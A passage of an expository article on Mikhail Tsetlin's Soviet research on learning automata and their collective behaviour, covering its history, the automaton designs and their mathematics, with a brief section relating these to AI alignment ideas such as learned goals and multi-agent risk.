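# Soviet research on goal-seeking automata and their collective behaviour, and its lessons for AI alignment

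## Tsetlin's circle and the question it asked

Mikhail Tsetlin (1924–1966), a Moscow physicist, engineer and mathematician, founded the theory of the collective behaviour of automata, a branch of Soviet cybernetics, in the early 1960s. An automaton in this theory is a machine with finitely many internal states that picks an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and changes state by a fixed rule. Tsetlin and his colleagues asked how well such a machine can do when it learns nothing about its surroundings except whether its last action brought a penalty. They then asked how well a group of these machines would do when each one's penalties depended on what the others did. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, now ask related questions about far larger learning machines.

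### From pseudoscience to official favour

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in 1947 and a year later published a book of that name, which treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject. The Soviet press soon attacked cybernetics. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, follows the campaign from 1950, when the journal *Literaturnaya gazeta* counted Wiener among the "charlatans and obscurantists" of capitalism and research libraries withdrew his book from regular circulation. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" that strove to turn workers into extensions of the machine. Peters knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and he reads the campaign as motivated by anti-Americanism and little concerned with cybernetic ideas themselves. Kirtchik (2023)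 notes in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that the campaign did not slow the building of computers, which was a high priority for the state and the military.

Stalin died in March 1953, and public efforts to rehabilitate cybernetics began two years later. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, introduces the first favourable account in the Soviet scientific press, by S. L. Sobolev, A. I. Kitov and A. A. Lyapunov. Nikita Khrushchev called for fully automatic factories at the 1956 party congress, where he also denounced Stalin. The Academy of Sciences founded a council for cybernetics in 1959 under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, and Wiener visited the country in June 1960. By then the rehabilitation was nearly complete. According to Gerovitch, in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, the slogan in the early 1960s was "science in the service of communism". Gerovitch also argues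 that cybernetics had become a reform movement, whose followers claimed that computer simulation brought a new objectivity and used it to challenge the existing order in science, economics and politics. In 1961, at the height of this movement, Tsetlin began to study how automata can learn to avoid penalties.

### The people and their institutions

Most accounts of the circle come from its friends. *Михаил Львович Цетлин и развитие кибернетики в СССР* (Levin, 2015), a Russian biography of Tsetlin, draws largely on the memoirs of colleagues and relatives, and cites Vyacheslav Ivanov's 1982 sketch of Tsetlin's life. The biography is admiring, but it gives specific dates and posts.

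Tsetlin entered the physics faculty of Moscow University in 1941 but left within months because of the war. He served at the front as a scout, then a radio operator, and finally in a unit that broadcast propaganda to the German lines. In 1947, on the advice of the mathematician Israel Gelfand, he started his physics degree again. By the time he graduated in December 1952, he had three papers in the country's leading scientific journal. But the campaign against "rootless cosmopolitans", which in practice meant Jews, was fully under way, and the best job his friends could find him was as a quality inspector in a radio equipment factory. He returned to the university as a graduate student in 1956 and within two years completed a dissertation on the analysis and synthesis of automata, a subject he had taken up as an undergraduate while working on the logic of control circuits. Lyapunov then invited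 him to join the department of the Steklov Mathematical Institute that later became the Institute of Applied Mathematics. From 1959 he was also the unpaid scientific secretary of Berg's council.

While still at the factory, he also began designing medical instruments with Viktor Gurfinkel, a medical scientist, and in 1957 they and four others built an artificial hand controlled by the electrical signals of the wearer's muscles. Most of his other medical devices never reached production, and Levin thinks this disappointment pushed him towards theoretical physiology. By 1959 he and Gelfand were running a seminar on the subject, which Berkinblit (2003) recalls in *Семинар Гельфанда и Цетлина по физиологии*. The seminar met at the Burdenko Institute of Neurosurgery because security at the Institute of Applied Mathematics was too strict for visitors. An attendance sheet from April 1963 lists 51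 people, including physiologists from the Institute of Biophysics, hospital doctors, engineers, mathematicians and students. Speakers often failed to finish because the two leaders interrupted and argued with each other.

Nikolai Bernstein, a physiologist who studied movement, gave one course of lectures, some of them in the institute's garden. He had lost his job after an official session enforced Ivan Pavlov's doctrines. *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology* (Gerovitch, 2003) covers the wider dispute between orthodox followers of Pavlov's reflex theory and the physiologists who took up cybernetics. Bernstein asked how a nervous system can simplify the task of controlling a body, and Tsetlin saw the automata partly as an answer. According to Levin, the work on groups of automata let Tsetlin explain, in language biologists could follow, the idea that complex control systems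 are hierarchies whose parts each solve an easier task than the whole.

Gelfand, the senior figure, ran two groups. His department at the Institute of Applied Mathematics worked on secret military projects. He founded the other, the laboratory of mathematical methods in biology at Moscow University, after the death of his young son. Andrei Toom, who joined the laboratory as a young mathematician, records in *Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro in 1963-1973* that it was meant to "work for life". Its recruits worked under Ilya Pyatetskii-Shapiro (also spelled Piatetski-Shapiro), a distinguished pure mathematician who supplied most of the circle's rigour and published a first paper on games of automata with Gelfand and Tsetlin in 1963. Not everyone wanted this rigour. When a speaker at the automata seminar admitted that he had not proved one of his theorems, somebody shouted "It is good that it is not proved!"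 Pyatetskii-Shapiro told Toom the story and added that of course there was nothing good about it.

Toom's list of the wider group includes V. Yu. Krylov and V. I. Krinsky, who each designed a variant of Tsetlin's automaton. Krinsky also wrote a paper with Pyatetskii-Shapiro and Toom on a simplified way to describe automata games. The bibliography *Andrei Toom's articles in Russian* lists it in the volume of Tsetlin's works that Berkinblit and Toom edited after Tsetlin's death. Vadim Stefanuk, another member, wrote his 1968 dissertation on collective behaviour and the control of communication networks. Literal Labs' *Biography of Michael Tsetlin* credits Stefanuk with the first implementation and theoretical study of a collective of Tsetlin's automata, in 1962, but it is a company's web page and so a weak authority on priority.

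Viktor Varshavsky was the central figure in Leningrad. He moved from a naval research institute to the computing centre of the Steklov Institute's Leningrad branch in 1960 (Levin 2014, *В.И. Варшавский*). He worked first on circuits built from threshold elements, then on groups of automata, the subject of his 1970 doctoral dissertation. Dmitry Pospelov, later head of a laboratory at the Academy's computing centre in Moscow, came from control engineering and psychology. From 1964 he ran a seminar on modelling human thought with the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin. Researchers from the two cities met every winter at a school near Leningrad. Kirtchik names Mikhail Bongard, of the Institute of Biophysics, as its organiser, while Levin names Varshavsky. Both say its purpose was for people working on automata, biology and pattern recognition to spend the days talking to one another.

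### Why decentralisation mattered to them

The research on automata had a political side, which the technical papers left out. Levin traces the subject to Tsetlin's wish to understand, and if possible improve, the social and economic order he lived in. Toom writes that the scientists around Gelfand saw their study of control as helping to make the country more democratic, and he quotes one of the parables Tsetlin taught with. In it, a prisoner eats and dresses worse than a free man, but his labour costs more, partly because somebody has to feed, clothe and guard him. A free man hands his salary to his wife, and his employer never needs to think about when he wants new shoes.

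Rivals of Tsetlin's circle favoured central control. Viktor Glushkov, the leading cyberneticist in Kiev, proposed a national automated system for running the economy, which he expected to take 15 to 20 years and cost 20 billion roubles. Varshavsky and Pospelov (1988) argue against such schemes in *Puppets Without Strings*, a popular book on the theory. They say that a centre cannot gather and process information fast enough, and give the example of a weather expert who could forecast tomorrow's weather with complete accuracy but needed a month to do it. They also claim that central control must fail in any system that has grown piecemeal, such as the world telephone network. The automata models cannot support such a broad conclusion, because in them the outcome depends on the rules by which the parts interact, and some of those rules leave a group of capable learners worse off.

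### A small animal in a large world

The theory rests on what Varshavsky and Pospelov call Tsetlin's hypothesis of simplicity, which holds that any sufficiently complex behaviour is a combination of many simple acts that take place together and interact in simple ways. They illustrate it with the cells of a body, the bees of a hive and the ants of an anthill. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because almost any behaviour can be described as a combination of simple acts if the acts are chosen afterwards. It becomes testable when someone specifies the acts and their interaction in advance and calculates what the group will do. Toom recalls that the circle dreamed of turning Tsetlin's parables into rigorous mathematics, and he admits that they did not achieve this, for lack of resources.

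The hypothesis also set Tsetlin against the game theory of his day. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Tsetlin objected that its Western form assumed players with unlimited intelligence. That assumption may suit a corporation with a staff of analysts, but most individuals have to play the games life imposes on them with little information and little capacity to process it. He therefore proposed to study games whose players were automata incapable of complicated thought. His favourite phrase for such a player was "a small animal in a large world". The title of Tsetlin (1963), *Finite automata and models of simple forms of behaviour*, reflects this focus on simple behaviour.

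The automata were modelled on real small animals. Varshavsky and Pospelov describe an experiment in which the American researcher Yerkes placed a worm at the foot of a T-shaped passage, under bright light that drove it towards the fork. A left turn took it through an electric field to a chamber of irritating salt solution. A right turn took it to a comfortable chamber that was dark and humid. Over many trials the worm learned to turn right every time. When the experimenter swapped the two sides, the worm kept turning right for several trials, despite the electric field and salt solution now on that side, and eventually learned to turn left.

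In the second experiment, which Varshavsky and Pospelov attribute to Thorndike, a hungry rat ran towards the smell of bait and met the same kind of fork, but now both passages gave electric shocks, each with its own fixed probability. After enough trials the rat preferred the passage where shocks were rarer. If the two probabilities were close together, it showed no noticeable preference. Varshavsky and Pospelov wrote for a general audience, left out most references and don't say how many trials were run, so their account is better evidence for where the model came from than for what rats can do.

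The rat's behaviour led Tsetlin to ask how complicated a device must be to do the same. He left out hunger, smell and the layout of the maze, and kept only a choice among a few actions, followed by a shock or no shock. His second question, about groups, comes from connecting the mazes, so that the chance of a shock in one depends on which way the animals in the others have turned. According to Levin, Tsetlin hoped that each participant could solve a problem much simpler than the group's, and that these partial solutions would add up to a solution for the whole.

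### The basic terms

The smallest automaton for the rat's problem has two states, "right" and "left", and in each state it takes the action of that name. A reward leaves the state unchanged, and a penalty switches the automaton to the other state. It keeps no record of earlier trials and makes no estimates. The number of states per action is called the memory depth, n, which is 1 here and higher in larger designs.

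A *penalty* is the unfavourable one of the two signals that can follow an action, and a reward is its absence. In the maze, the shock is the penalty. This yes-or-no signal gives no information about what would have happened in the other passage.

A *stationary random environment* penalises action i with a probability p_i that stays the same over time and that the automaton does not know. A list of these probabilities describes the environment completely. Varshavsky and Pospelov use the list (0.9, 0.4) for the rat, which on average receives a shock on nine out of ten trips to the right and four out of ten to the left. The worm's maze is not stationary, because exchanging its sides changes the probabilities.

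A little experience can mislead the rat even in this simple environment. Suppose it tries each passage once. With probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, it gets a shock only on the right, which correctly suggests that the left passage is better. With probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, it gets a shock only on the left, which suggests the opposite. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.42, both trips end the same way and give no evidence about which passage is better. A learner therefore needs to accumulate evidence, and an automaton can do this only through its states.

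The *average penalty*, M, is the long-run share of steps on which the automaton is penalised. If it spends a share x_i of its steps on action i, then

M = x_1 p_1 + x_2 p_2 + … + x_k p_k,

where k is the number of actions. A rat that chose by tossing a coin in the (0.9, 0.4) maze would have M = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. One that went left three times out of four would have M = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525. The lowest possible value is 0.4, for a rat that always goes left. Tsetlin called behaviour expedient if its average penalty is lower than the coin-tosser's, so in this maze anything below 0.65 qualifies.

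A *Nash point*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a distribution of players over actions in which no player can gain by moving alone. Suppose three animals each choose daily between two feeding places. At place A, each animal finds food with probability 0.9 if it is alone, 0.6 if two are there, and 0.3 if all three are. At place B, each animal finds food with probability 0.5, however many come. Two animals at A and one at B form a Nash point, because either animal at A would drop from 0.6 to 0.5 by leaving, and the one at B would drop from 0.5 to 0.3 by joining them. Together the three collect an average of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7 meals a day. With one animal at A and two at B, they would collect 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, but this arrangement does not last if each animal looks after only itself, because either animal at B can raise its own chance from 0.5 to 0.6 by moving to A.

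### Alignment and the three grades of anticipation

Two ideas from AI alignment apply to these models. Developers train many modern AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The *learned goal* is what the trained system turns out to pursue, which may differ from what the scores were meant to teach. A program trained only in mazes whose exit is on the right may have learned to find exits or merely to turn right, and its training scores would be the same either way. Moving the exit would show which it had learned, much as swapping the sides of the worm's maze showed that the worm kept turning right after this had stopped being useful. *Multi-agent risk* is the risk that several AI systems cause harm through the way they interact, even if each does exactly what its owner wants. The three animals at their feeding places are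 a harmless example. None of them makes a mistake, yet together they get a fifth of a meal a day less than they could.

Resemblances like these encourage large claims about who had the ideas first. In his biography of Varshavsky, Levin writes that Western specialists in computing and mathematical economics in effect repeated the Soviet ideas many years later under the name of multi-agent systems. Such a claim can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength.

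The strongest is that the old and the modern work contain the same mathematical result, with the same assumptions and conclusion once one translates the notation. For example, Tsetlin's stationary random environment is what machine learning researchers call a Bernoulli bandit, a row of slot machines that each pay out with a fixed unknown probability. Any theorem about the average penalty in one therefore also holds for the other.

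A weaker claim is that the same phenomenon appears in a different model. An automaton and a large neural network may both keep repeating a once-successful action after conditions change, and the simpler automaton can show how this happens. But the formula for how long the automaton persists does not apply to the network, so researchers still have to measure the network's behaviour.

The weakest likeness is only in the words. Varshavsky and Pospelov call some of their machines "reckless" and others "cautious", but the labels refer only to different rules for changing state. A developer who describes an AI system as cautious usually means that it declines dangerous requests or asks before it acts. The shared adjective does not justify drawing conclusions about either kind of system from the other.

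## A single automaton that learns the better action

Tsetlin called behaviour expedient if its average penalty, M, was lower than the coin-tosser's, which is a weak standard. In the (0.9, 0.4) maze, the coin-tosser has M = 0.65, so a machine with M = 0.649 would pass, although it would receive over 60 per cent more penalties than one that always went left.

Later writers added stricter grades. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, call a learner optimal if its expected average penalty falls in the long run to the lowest of the p_i. They call it ε-optimal if a designer can set its parameters to bring the long-run penalty within any chosen margin ε of that minimum. The Soviet term "asymptotically optimal" describes ε-optimality in a family of automata whose parameter is memory depth. No member of the family reaches the minimum, but a deep enough one comes within any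 chosen margin of it.

The smallest automaton, with depth 1, already behaves expediently. It changes action after every penalty, so a visit to action i lasts 1/p_i trials on average. It takes the actions in turn and visits each equally often, which makes its share of time on action i proportional to 1/p_i. Its average penalty is therefore

M = k / (1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + … + 1/p_k).

This is the harmonic mean of the penalty probabilities. Choosing every action equally often gives their ordinary mean, which is higher unless all the probabilities are equal. In the rat's maze, visits last 1.11 trials on the right and 2.5 on the left, so M is 2/3.61, or about 0.554.

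### The linear tactic automaton

To do better, the automaton has to keep a good action despite occasional penalties. Tsetlin's linear tactic automaton does this by having n states for each action instead of one. Varshavsky and Pospelov draw it as a daisy with one petal per action. A reward moves the automaton one state deeper into its petal, unless it is in the deepest state, where it stays. A penalty moves it one state back. If it is in the shallowest state, a penalty moves it to the shallowest state of the next petal, and the action changes.

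A rat-machine of depth 2 has a shallow and a deep state for each side. If it starts in the shallow state for "right", a shock sends it to the shallow state for "left". A trip without a shock then takes it to the deep left state. One shock there only brings it back to the shallow left state, so it still goes left on the next trial. From the deep state, it tries the right again only after two shocks in a row.

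Its long-run behaviour follows from counting how often it crosses between neighbouring states. Let s_j be the share of trials that it spends in state j of action i, where state 1 is the shallowest. It cannot move up from state j to j+1 twice without moving down in between, so in the long run the two crossings are equally frequent:

s_j (1 − p_i) = s_(j+1) p_i.

Each state therefore has r_i = (1 − p_i)/p_i times the share of the one before it. The automaton also leaves every action equally often, and it leaves action i only through a penalty in state 1, so s_1 p_i has the same value, c, for every action. This gives s_1 = c/p_i. Adding up the n states of the petal shows that the time spent on action i is proportional to

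T_i = (1/p_i) (1 + r_i + r_i² + … + r_i^(n−1)).

Since c is the number of visits per trial, T_i is also the average length of one visit to action i. The average penalty is then M = (p_1 T_1 + … + p_k T_k)/(T_1 + … + T_k).

In the rat's maze, r is 1/9 on the right and 1.5 on the left. At depth 2, the average visit lasts 1.23 trials on the right and 6.25 on the left, and M falls to 0.482. At depth 4, the visits last 1.25 and 20.3 trials, and M is 0.429. The change from depth 2 to depth 4 more than triples the length of visits on the left but barely affects those on the right, because the machine rarely gets deep enough there to use the extra depth. At depth 10, M is 0.402, against a minimum of 0.4.

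Varshavsky and Pospelov work through a more lopsided case, with three actions, depth 4, and penalty probabilities of 0.9, 0.0001 and 0.8. If the automaton starts in the second state of the first petal, it has a 0.81 probability of leaving that petal after two trials. Once it reaches the deepest state of the second petal, only a run of penalties can make it leave, and the probability of four in a row is 10^−16. The formula gives an average visit of about 10^16 trials, or some 300 million years at one trial a second.

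The machine is also easy to build. Mackie (1980), in *Theory and application of learning automata*, describes a two-action version made from a 12-bit counter, which has 4,096 states and so allows depths up to 2,048. The counter's top bit is the action, and the environment's reply moves the count up or down. When Mackie set the two penalty probabilities close together, his measurements differed slightly from the theory, which he traced to flaws in the circuit that generated the random penalties.

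### Why the best action must succeed half the time

The convergence theorem has a condition. Varshavsky and Pospelov state it as a requirement that the lowest penalty probability not exceed 0.5, and the formula for T_i shows where it comes from. If p_i is below 1/2, then r_i is greater than 1 and the sum grows without limit as states are added. If p_i is above 1/2, then r_i is less than 1, and even with infinitely many states the sum stops at a finite value, which makes

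T_i = 1/(2p_i − 1).

When an action's penalty probability p_i is above 1/2, an automaton performing it receives more penalties than rewards on average, so it drifts towards the exit by an average of 2p_i − 1 states per trial. It seldom reaches the states farthest from the exit, so they do little to keep it on that action.

Suppose the maze has penalty probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With unlimited memory, the automaton's visits last an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 trials on the worse side and 1/0.2 = 5 trials on the better side. It therefore spends a fifth of its time on the worse side, and M = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The minimum is 0.60 and the coin-tosser's figure is 0.75, so the behaviour is expedient but not close to optimal, even with unlimited memory.

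If both probabilities are below 1/2, visits to both actions lengthen without limit as n grows, but visits to the better one lengthen faster, so M approaches the minimum. A probability of exactly 1/2 also satisfies the condition, although T_i is then only 2n and convergence is slow. In a (0.9, 0.5) maze, an automaton of depth 10 still has M = 0.524.

Mackie describes the three cases in terms of stability. An action is stable if the automaton tends to move deeper into it and unstable if the automaton tends to move out. With one penalty probability on each side of 1/2, only the better action is stable, and the automaton finds it quickly. With both above 1/2, neither action is stable, and the automaton stays near its shallow states and keeps switching actions. With both below 1/2, both actions are stable, and the automaton can stay with the wrong one for a long time before a run of penalties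 makes it switch. The theorem covers this last case, but it guarantees a good average only over a period long enough to include many such switches.

### Three designs without the condition

Krinsky, Robbins and Krylov each proposed an automaton whose penalty rate approaches the minimum in every stationary environment. All three designs make it harder for the automaton to leave an action that brings more penalties than rewards.

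Krinsky's automaton responds to a penalty exactly as Tsetlin's does, but any reward sends it straight to the deepest state of its petal. Varshavsky and Pospelov call it "trusting". From the deepest state, only n penalties in a row can make it change action, whatever happened earlier. The average length of a visit works out at

T_i = 1/p_i^n.

If action i is penalised with probability p_i, a run of n penalties takes (1 − p_i^n)/((1 − p_i) p_i^n) trials on average to appear. The automaton enters an action in its shallowest state. A penalty on the first trial, with probability p_i, ends the visit. A reward, with probability 1 − p_i, moves the automaton to the deepest state, and it then stays until a full run of n penalties occurs. The average visit therefore lasts one trial plus (1 − p_i) times the average wait for that run, which equals 1/p_i^n trials. In the (0.9, 0.6) maze, the automaton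 spends (0.9/0.6)^n = 1.5^n times as long on the better side as on the worse side. This ratio grows without limit as n increases, so it no longer matters that both penalty probabilities are above one half.

The second design is Krinsky's with one change: when the automaton switches to a new action, it goes directly to the deepest state there. Each visit therefore lasts the full wait, which averages (1 − p_i^n)/((1 − p_i) p_i^n) trials, and even a bad action gets at least n trials. Varshavsky and Pospelov attribute the design to "G. Robbins", probably the American statistician Herbert Robbins, since H often becomes G in transliteration through Russian. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020) cites his article "A sequential decision problem with a finite memory".

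Krylov kept Tsetlin's response to rewards and made the response to penalties random, but accounts of his rule disagree about what the automaton does after a penalty. Varshavsky and Pospelov write that it tosses a coin and either takes Tsetlin's step back or stays where it is. Dimitrichenko (2024) repeats this version in *Анализ целесообразного поведения различных типов автоматов в условиях игры в размещения*, and *A Novel Multi-Step Finite-State Automaton for Arbitrarily Deterministic Tsetlin Machine Learning* (2020) gives what is in effect the same rule. In Mackie's account, the automaton tosses a coin and either steps back or steps deeper, as it would after a reward.

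Only Mackie's version, in which the automaton steps deeper after half its penalties, fits the claim that everyone makes for the design. This automaton moves back with probability p_i/2 and deeper with probability 1 − p_i/2, so it is equivalent to a linear tactic automaton in an environment whose penalty probabilities are all halved. No halved probability can exceed 1/2, so Tsetlin's condition always holds, and halving does not change which action is best. If the automaton stays put instead, it still moves back with probability p_i/2 but moves deeper only with probability 1 − p_i. The ratio between neighbouring states becomes 2(1 − p_i)/p_i, which exceeds 1 only if p_i is below 2/3. Staying put therefore raises Tsetlin's limit from 1/2 to 2/3 but does not remove it. In a (0.9, 0.8) maze, M for a stay-put automaton would be about 0.836 even with unlimited memory, above the minimum of 0.8.

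Thathachar and Oommen (1983) support the same conclusion in *On the Essential Equivalence of Two Families of Learning Automata*. They prove that a Krylov automaton in one environment is equivalent to a Tsetlin automaton with the same number of states in another. A Tsetlin automaton always moves when it is in the middle of a petal, so a machine that sometimes stood still there could not match it step for step.

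The table compares the designs in the (0.9, 0.6) maze, with Krylov's rule in the form Mackie gives. All its figures follow from the formulas for T_i.

| Design | M at depth 1 | M at depth 4 | M at depth 10 | M with unlimited depth | Trials per visit at depth 10, worse side | Trials per visit at depth 10, better side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear tactic | 0.720 | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 1.25 | 4.9 |
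| Krinsky | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 2.9 | 165 |
| Robbins | 0.720 | 0.671 | 0.613 | 0.600 | 18.7 | 411 |
| Krylov | 0.720 | 0.644 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 64 | about 12,000 |

Krylov's design has the lowest average penalty at depth 10, but it stays on the worse action for long periods. An average visit there lasts 64 trials and brings 64 × 0.3, or about 19, more penalties than the same number of trials on the better action. At its long-run rate, Krinsky's automaton takes almost 3,800 trials to accumulate that many extra penalties. On his oscilloscope, Mackie saw a Krylov automaton of depth 8, with penalty probabilities of 7/8 and 5/8, move from the better action to the worse one, stay there for a time and then move back. Someone with only a few hundred trials might well prefer Krinsky's automaton, although both designs are asymptotically optimal.

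### People at the buttons

Soviet researchers also put people in the position of the automaton. M. Alekseev, M. Zalkind and V. Kushnarev seated each subject in an isolated room that held only a chair and a panel with two buttons. The subject pressed one button at a time. A click in the earphones counted as a reward and silence as a penalty. Each button had a fixed probability of producing a click. The subject did not know these probabilities and had to collect as many clicks as possible.

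If one button always clicked, the subjects soon found it and pressed nothing else. A depth-1 automaton would do the same, because it never leaves an action that brings no penalties. But when the buttons had penalty probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the subjects mostly pressed the better button but occasionally tried the other, usually heard no click, and returned. According to Varshavsky and Pospelov, the subjects collected rewards on 62 per cent of trials. Pressing only the better button would have given 80 per cent, so they must have pressed it about 70 per cent of the time.

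The investigators concluded that people behave like linear tactic automata with a depth of 1, 2 or 3. The reward figure does not support this very well. In the same environment, the formula gives automata of those depths rewards on 68, 76 and 79 per cent of trials, so the subjects did worse than the automaton of depth 1. Perhaps the investigators matched the pattern of switching rather than the score, but Varshavsky and Pospelov don't explain the comparison or say how many people took part. They also cite the experiments as proof that human behaviour is often not even expedient. However, the subjects did better than the 50 per cent they would have scored by choosing at random, so their behaviour was expedient by Tsetlin's definition.

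I. Muchnik and O. Kobrinskaya went further and concluded that the rats in Thorndike's experiments had much larger memories, in this respect, than people. But Varshavsky and Pospelov suggest another explanation, that the subjects were tempted to see what would happen if they changed buttons. A person who suspects that the buttons might change has a good reason to keep checking the worse one, and this loses clicks only because the experimenter has fixed the probabilities. The automaton does no such checking and leaves a good action only when penalties make it switch.

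### Limits on a small memory

Around 1970, the American researchers Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out how well a machine with a given number of states can do at best on a closely related problem, which *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) reviews. The machine receives a stream of random signals and has to decide which of two known probability distributions produced it. The obvious solution is a counter that moves one step up or down with each signal and cannot move past either end. Its probability of error falls exponentially as states are added, but not as fast as it would with the best design.

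In a maze whose two penalty probabilities add up to 1, the linear tactic automaton is exactly this counter. If the probability of a shock is 0.75 on the right and 0.25 on the left, a shock on the right and a safe trip on the left each have probability 0.75. They are equally good evidence for the left, and each moves the automaton one step in the same direction. In this maze, the automaton spends 3^n times as long on the left as on the right. With four states (n = 2), it is on the wrong side for 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of its trials.

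Hellman and Cover improved the counter by making its end states sticky. When the evidence favours leaving an end state, the machine leaves only with a small probability δ. It therefore spends nearly all its time in the two end states, where it is least likely to be wrong. In the four-state example, the ratio of time on the left to time on the right rises towards 3³ = 27 as δ shrinks, and the share of time on the wrong side falls towards 1/28, or 3.6 per cent. A four-state machine can come arbitrarily close to this limit but cannot reach it, and a smaller δ makes it slower to correct errors. The same limit applies to an automaton that must handle both this maze and its mirror image. Tsetlin's design is therefore not the best use of four states, since it has M = 0.30 and a sticky machine can approach 0.268.

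### The cost of learning

An average over an endless run does not measure how much reward the learner loses while learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from rewards by trial and error, call a guarantee of eventual convergence "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". They point out that a learner that quickly reaches 99 per cent of the best performance may be preferable to one that is sure to reach 100 per cent but starts slowly. They recommend *regret* as a measure. It is the reward a learner can expect to lose by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the first trial, and it counts every mistake in full, whenever it occurs.

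By this measure, every automaton in the table keeps adding losses however long it runs. The rat-machine of depth 4 has M = 0.429 in a maze where 0.4 is possible, so it takes about 29 unnecessary shocks in every thousand trials, and this rate does not fall with time. A proof in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (2020) shows why finite memory leads to this. Suppose that from each of its states a machine has some chance of soon taking an action that is not the best. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is greater than zero, so the machine loses at least a fixed amount per trial on average, forever. A machine could avoid this by having a state from which it never changes its action, but in some environments that action will be the wrong one.

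A learner whose memory can grow avoids this dilemma. It can keep a tally of penalties for each action, normally take the action with the better record, and try the others at ever longer intervals. Its estimates become arbitrarily accurate while the share of trials spent on checking falls towards zero, so its average regret also tends to zero. Kaelbling and colleagues describe two more refined methods of this kind. In the Bayesian method, the learner starts by assuming that every value of the reward probability is equally likely. After w rewards in n trials of an action, it estimates the chance of another reward as (w + 1)/(n + 2), and it works backwards from the last trial to find the choice with the highest expected total reward. A rat that has had one shock on the right and one safe trip on the left would estimate its chance of a safe trip as 1/3 on the right and 2/3 on the left. John Gittins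 found a simpler method for learners that value later rewards less than earlier ones. Each action gets an index that depends only on its own n and w, and always taking the action with the highest index is optimal.

Both methods need numbers that grow with every trial, whereas the automaton needs only its current state. A common way to find the best automaton of a given size is to compare worst cases. For the depth-1 automaton with two actions, the gap between M and the minimum is p_1(p_2 − p_1)/(p_1 + p_2), where p_1 is the lower probability. The gap is widest, at about 0.17, when p_2 is 1 and p_1 is about 0.41. A minimax design makes the widest gap as small as possible. Kolnogorov (1998), in *On Optimal Behavior of Finite Automata in a Random Medium*, proposes a solution to this problem for automata with a fixed number of states. Kolnogorov (2011), in *Finding minimax strategy and minimax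 risk in a random environment*, drops the restriction to automata and obtains the minimax strategy by solving the Bayesian problem for the least favourable starting assumptions, which allows a computer to find the strategy numerically.

Another line of work used a form of variable-structure automaton, which keeps a probability for each action instead of a ladder of states and adjusts these probabilities after every trial. In the linear reward–penalty scheme, a reward raises the probability of the action just taken and a penalty lowers it. For two actions and equal step sizes, the expected adjustment is zero where x_1 p_1 = x_2 p_2, with x_i the probability of taking action i. The same condition holds for the depth-1 automaton, and in the rat's maze it again gives M = 0.554. Narendra and Thathachar report that the scheme becomes ε-optimal if the learner ignores penalties. This helps because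 even the best action brings some penalties, which would otherwise push the learner away from it.

The improved scheme's action probabilities end up at 0 or 1, and there is always some chance that the wrong action ends up with probability 1. Smaller steps reduce this chance but slow the learning. Researchers at first reported the scheme as optimal, a mistake that Narendra and Thathachar correct.

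*Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (2026) introduces a new reward–penalty rule for learners arranged in levels, where a parent learner selects among child learners. It proves that the rule converges for a single selector whose children respond with fixed probabilities, as in Tsetlin's stationary environment. It is still an open question whether the whole hierarchy converges when all its levels learn at once.

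## Environments that change or break the designer's assumptions

In a stationary environment, an automaton has to find the better action only once. Tsetlin also put his automata in a *switching environment*, which changes at random or periodically between several stationary ones. Varshavsky and Pospelov describe the random kind by a table whose entry P_ij is the probability that environment j follows environment i on the next trial. The automaton is given neither this table nor the penalty probabilities, and it gets no signal when the environment switches.

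### Weddings and funerals

Their example is Simple Simon, a folktale fool who weeps at a wedding and gets beaten for it. He next meets a funeral procession and, remembering the beating, jokes and dances, so the mourners beat him too. If action 1 is weeping and action 2 is dancing, the wedding is the environment (1, 0) and the funeral is (0, 1).

Suppose weddings and funerals strictly alternate. An automaton of depth 1 that weeps at a wedding gets a penalty and switches to dancing, but the next event is a funeral, so it gets another penalty and switches back to weeping for the next wedding. Even if its first action is right, it gets a penalty on every trial from the second onwards. Its average penalty is therefore M = 1, while choosing by coin toss would give M = 0.5.

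A deeper linear tactic automaton does little better. If it gets a penalty in its shallowest state, it changes action and enters the same cycle. From any other start, it gets a penalty on every second trial and never changes its action, so M = 0.5. But a machine that repeats an action after a penalty and changes it after a reward would get at most one penalty. Simon fails because his rule assumes that whatever got him beaten today will get him beaten tomorrow.

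The assumption is sound if switches are rare. Let δ be the probability of a switch between one trial and the next. After each trial, the depth-1 automaton is set to the action that was right on that trial, so it gets a penalty only if the environment then switches. Therefore M = δ, and the automaton's behaviour is expedient if δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the past gives no information about the next event, so no machine can do better than tossing a coin.

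### The best memory depth

Varshavsky and Pospelov report computer simulations of linear tactic automata in a milder version of Simon's world. In one environment, the first action had a high penalty probability and the second a low one, and in the other these were reversed. For each value of δ, a particular memory depth gave the lowest average penalty. Other designs that do well in stationary environments gave the same kind of result. They consider it "unequivocally proved experimentally" that no mechanism can behave expediently in every changing environment. The case δ = 1/2 does prove this, but simulations of a few designs cannot.

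They also say that nobody can calculate the best depth in advance. In fact Tsetlin had published a formula in 1961 for two mirror-image environments, with penalty probabilities (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p), which Mackie reproduces:

M = 1/2 − (a − 1)² (cosh ny − 1) / (2D), where

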